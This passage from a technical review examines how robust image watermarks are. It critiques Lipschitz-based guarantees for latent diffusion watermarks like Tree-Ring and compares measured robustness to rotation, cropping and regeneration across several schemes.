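Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, apply Lipschitz constants to a different kind of mark. A diffusion model makes an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Latent-based watermarks such as Tree-Ring hide a pattern in that starting point, and the detector runs the process backwards to recover it. Yeh and colleagues bound the constants of the two directions by

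$$L_{\text{forwards}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_0}{\bar{\alpha}_T}}, \qquad L_{\text{backwards}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_T}{1-\alpha_0}}$$

where α₀ is the share of the variance that belongs to the image at the cleanest step, and ᾱ_T is the share at the noisiest. With shares of 99.9% and 0.5%, the bounds are about 14 and 32, so a small change to the picture could become a much larger change in the recovered pattern.

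They then derive which edits a mark provably withstands. Let r be the error in the recovered pattern when nobody has edited the image, and R the largest error the detector accepts. Among edits that don't move the image too far, the guarantee covers those whose own Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\frac{R}{L_{\text{detect}}\,L_{\text{generate}}\,r} - 1$$

where the two constants describe the whole of detection and the whole of generation. Their product can't be below 1, because the theory assumes that detection exactly undoes generation.

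For Tree-Ring, this guarantee is empty at the measured values. At a false positive rate of 1%, R is 77.1, and the average error without any edit is 53.7. Even if the product of the constants were 1, the limit would be 0.44. Leaving an image alone has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is above this limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that Tree-Ring will detect its watermark in unedited images, although in practice it does.

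A guarantee this weak doesn't prove that the mark is fragile. An upper bound above 1 allows attacks to grow during detection but doesn't ensure that they will, although Yeh and colleagues write that the expansion "mathematically guarantees" it. Their bound for the forward direction also assumes that the distribution of noisy images is log-concave and so has only one peak, which is implausible for a model that generates both cats and cars. They acknowledge that their assumptions about the denoiser and the exact reversal may fail in practice.

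Their experiments are better evidence of a weakness. Rotating an image by only 5 degrees clearly moved Tree-Ring's recovered pattern away from the original, even though the pattern's rings should make it insensitive to rotation.

Yeh and colleagues recommend watermarks that work outside the diffusion process, because these avoid steps that can amplify a change. One of their examples is PixelSeal, whose decoder had the largest constant in Gesny and Giboulot's measurements. Avoiding the diffusion process evidently doesn't remove the amplification if the watermark uses a neural decoder with no limit on its slope.

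### Edits that no norm bound can cover

Cropping, rotation and regeneration by a generative model can leave a picture acceptable to people while changing its pixel values far beyond any small norm bound. In the example, shifting a 128 × 128 image sideways by one pixel changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 22, ten times the length of a mark at 40 dB. A certified radius can't exceed the length of the mark, so no ℓ2 certificate for an invisible mark of that strength can cover even this small shift, however tight the proof.

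A guarantee for such edits has to describe the edits themselves. Pautov and colleagues tried this by also writing the message into the magnitude of the image's Fourier transform, which doesn't change when the image shifts, and into a related quantity that doesn't change when it rotates. They tested the method on images in which the message had been embedded successfully. With the pixel pairs alone, the detector recognised none of the images after small shifts or after rotations of up to 10 degrees. With all three marks, it recognised 96.2% of the shifted images and 48.9% of the rotated ones, but detection after JPEG compression fell from 72.4% to 56.3%. In theory the two quantities are exactly constant, but real images have edges and a finite number of pixels, which is probably why detection still failed on many of the rotated images.

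Protecting a watermark against one geometric edit can also weaken it against another. Gesny and Giboulot note that older watermarks built to withstand rotation, scaling and shifts lost their robustness to cropping. Neural watermarks can learn to withstand both, but without a proof of robustness. Gesny and Giboulot measured how many bits an ideal error-correcting code could still deliver after each edit, for marks at 48 dB. PixelSeal fell from 240 bits to 221 after a 90-degree rotation and to 192 after a crop to 60%. TrustMark fell from 61 bits to less than one after either edit.

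A rotation can be described by a single angle, but regeneration is harder to describe mathematically because people must judge whether the redrawn picture is an acceptable copy. In Gesny and Giboulot's tests, light regeneration left PixelSeal with 133 bits and SNW with 368. The strongest regeneration left all four tested watermarks with less than one bit.
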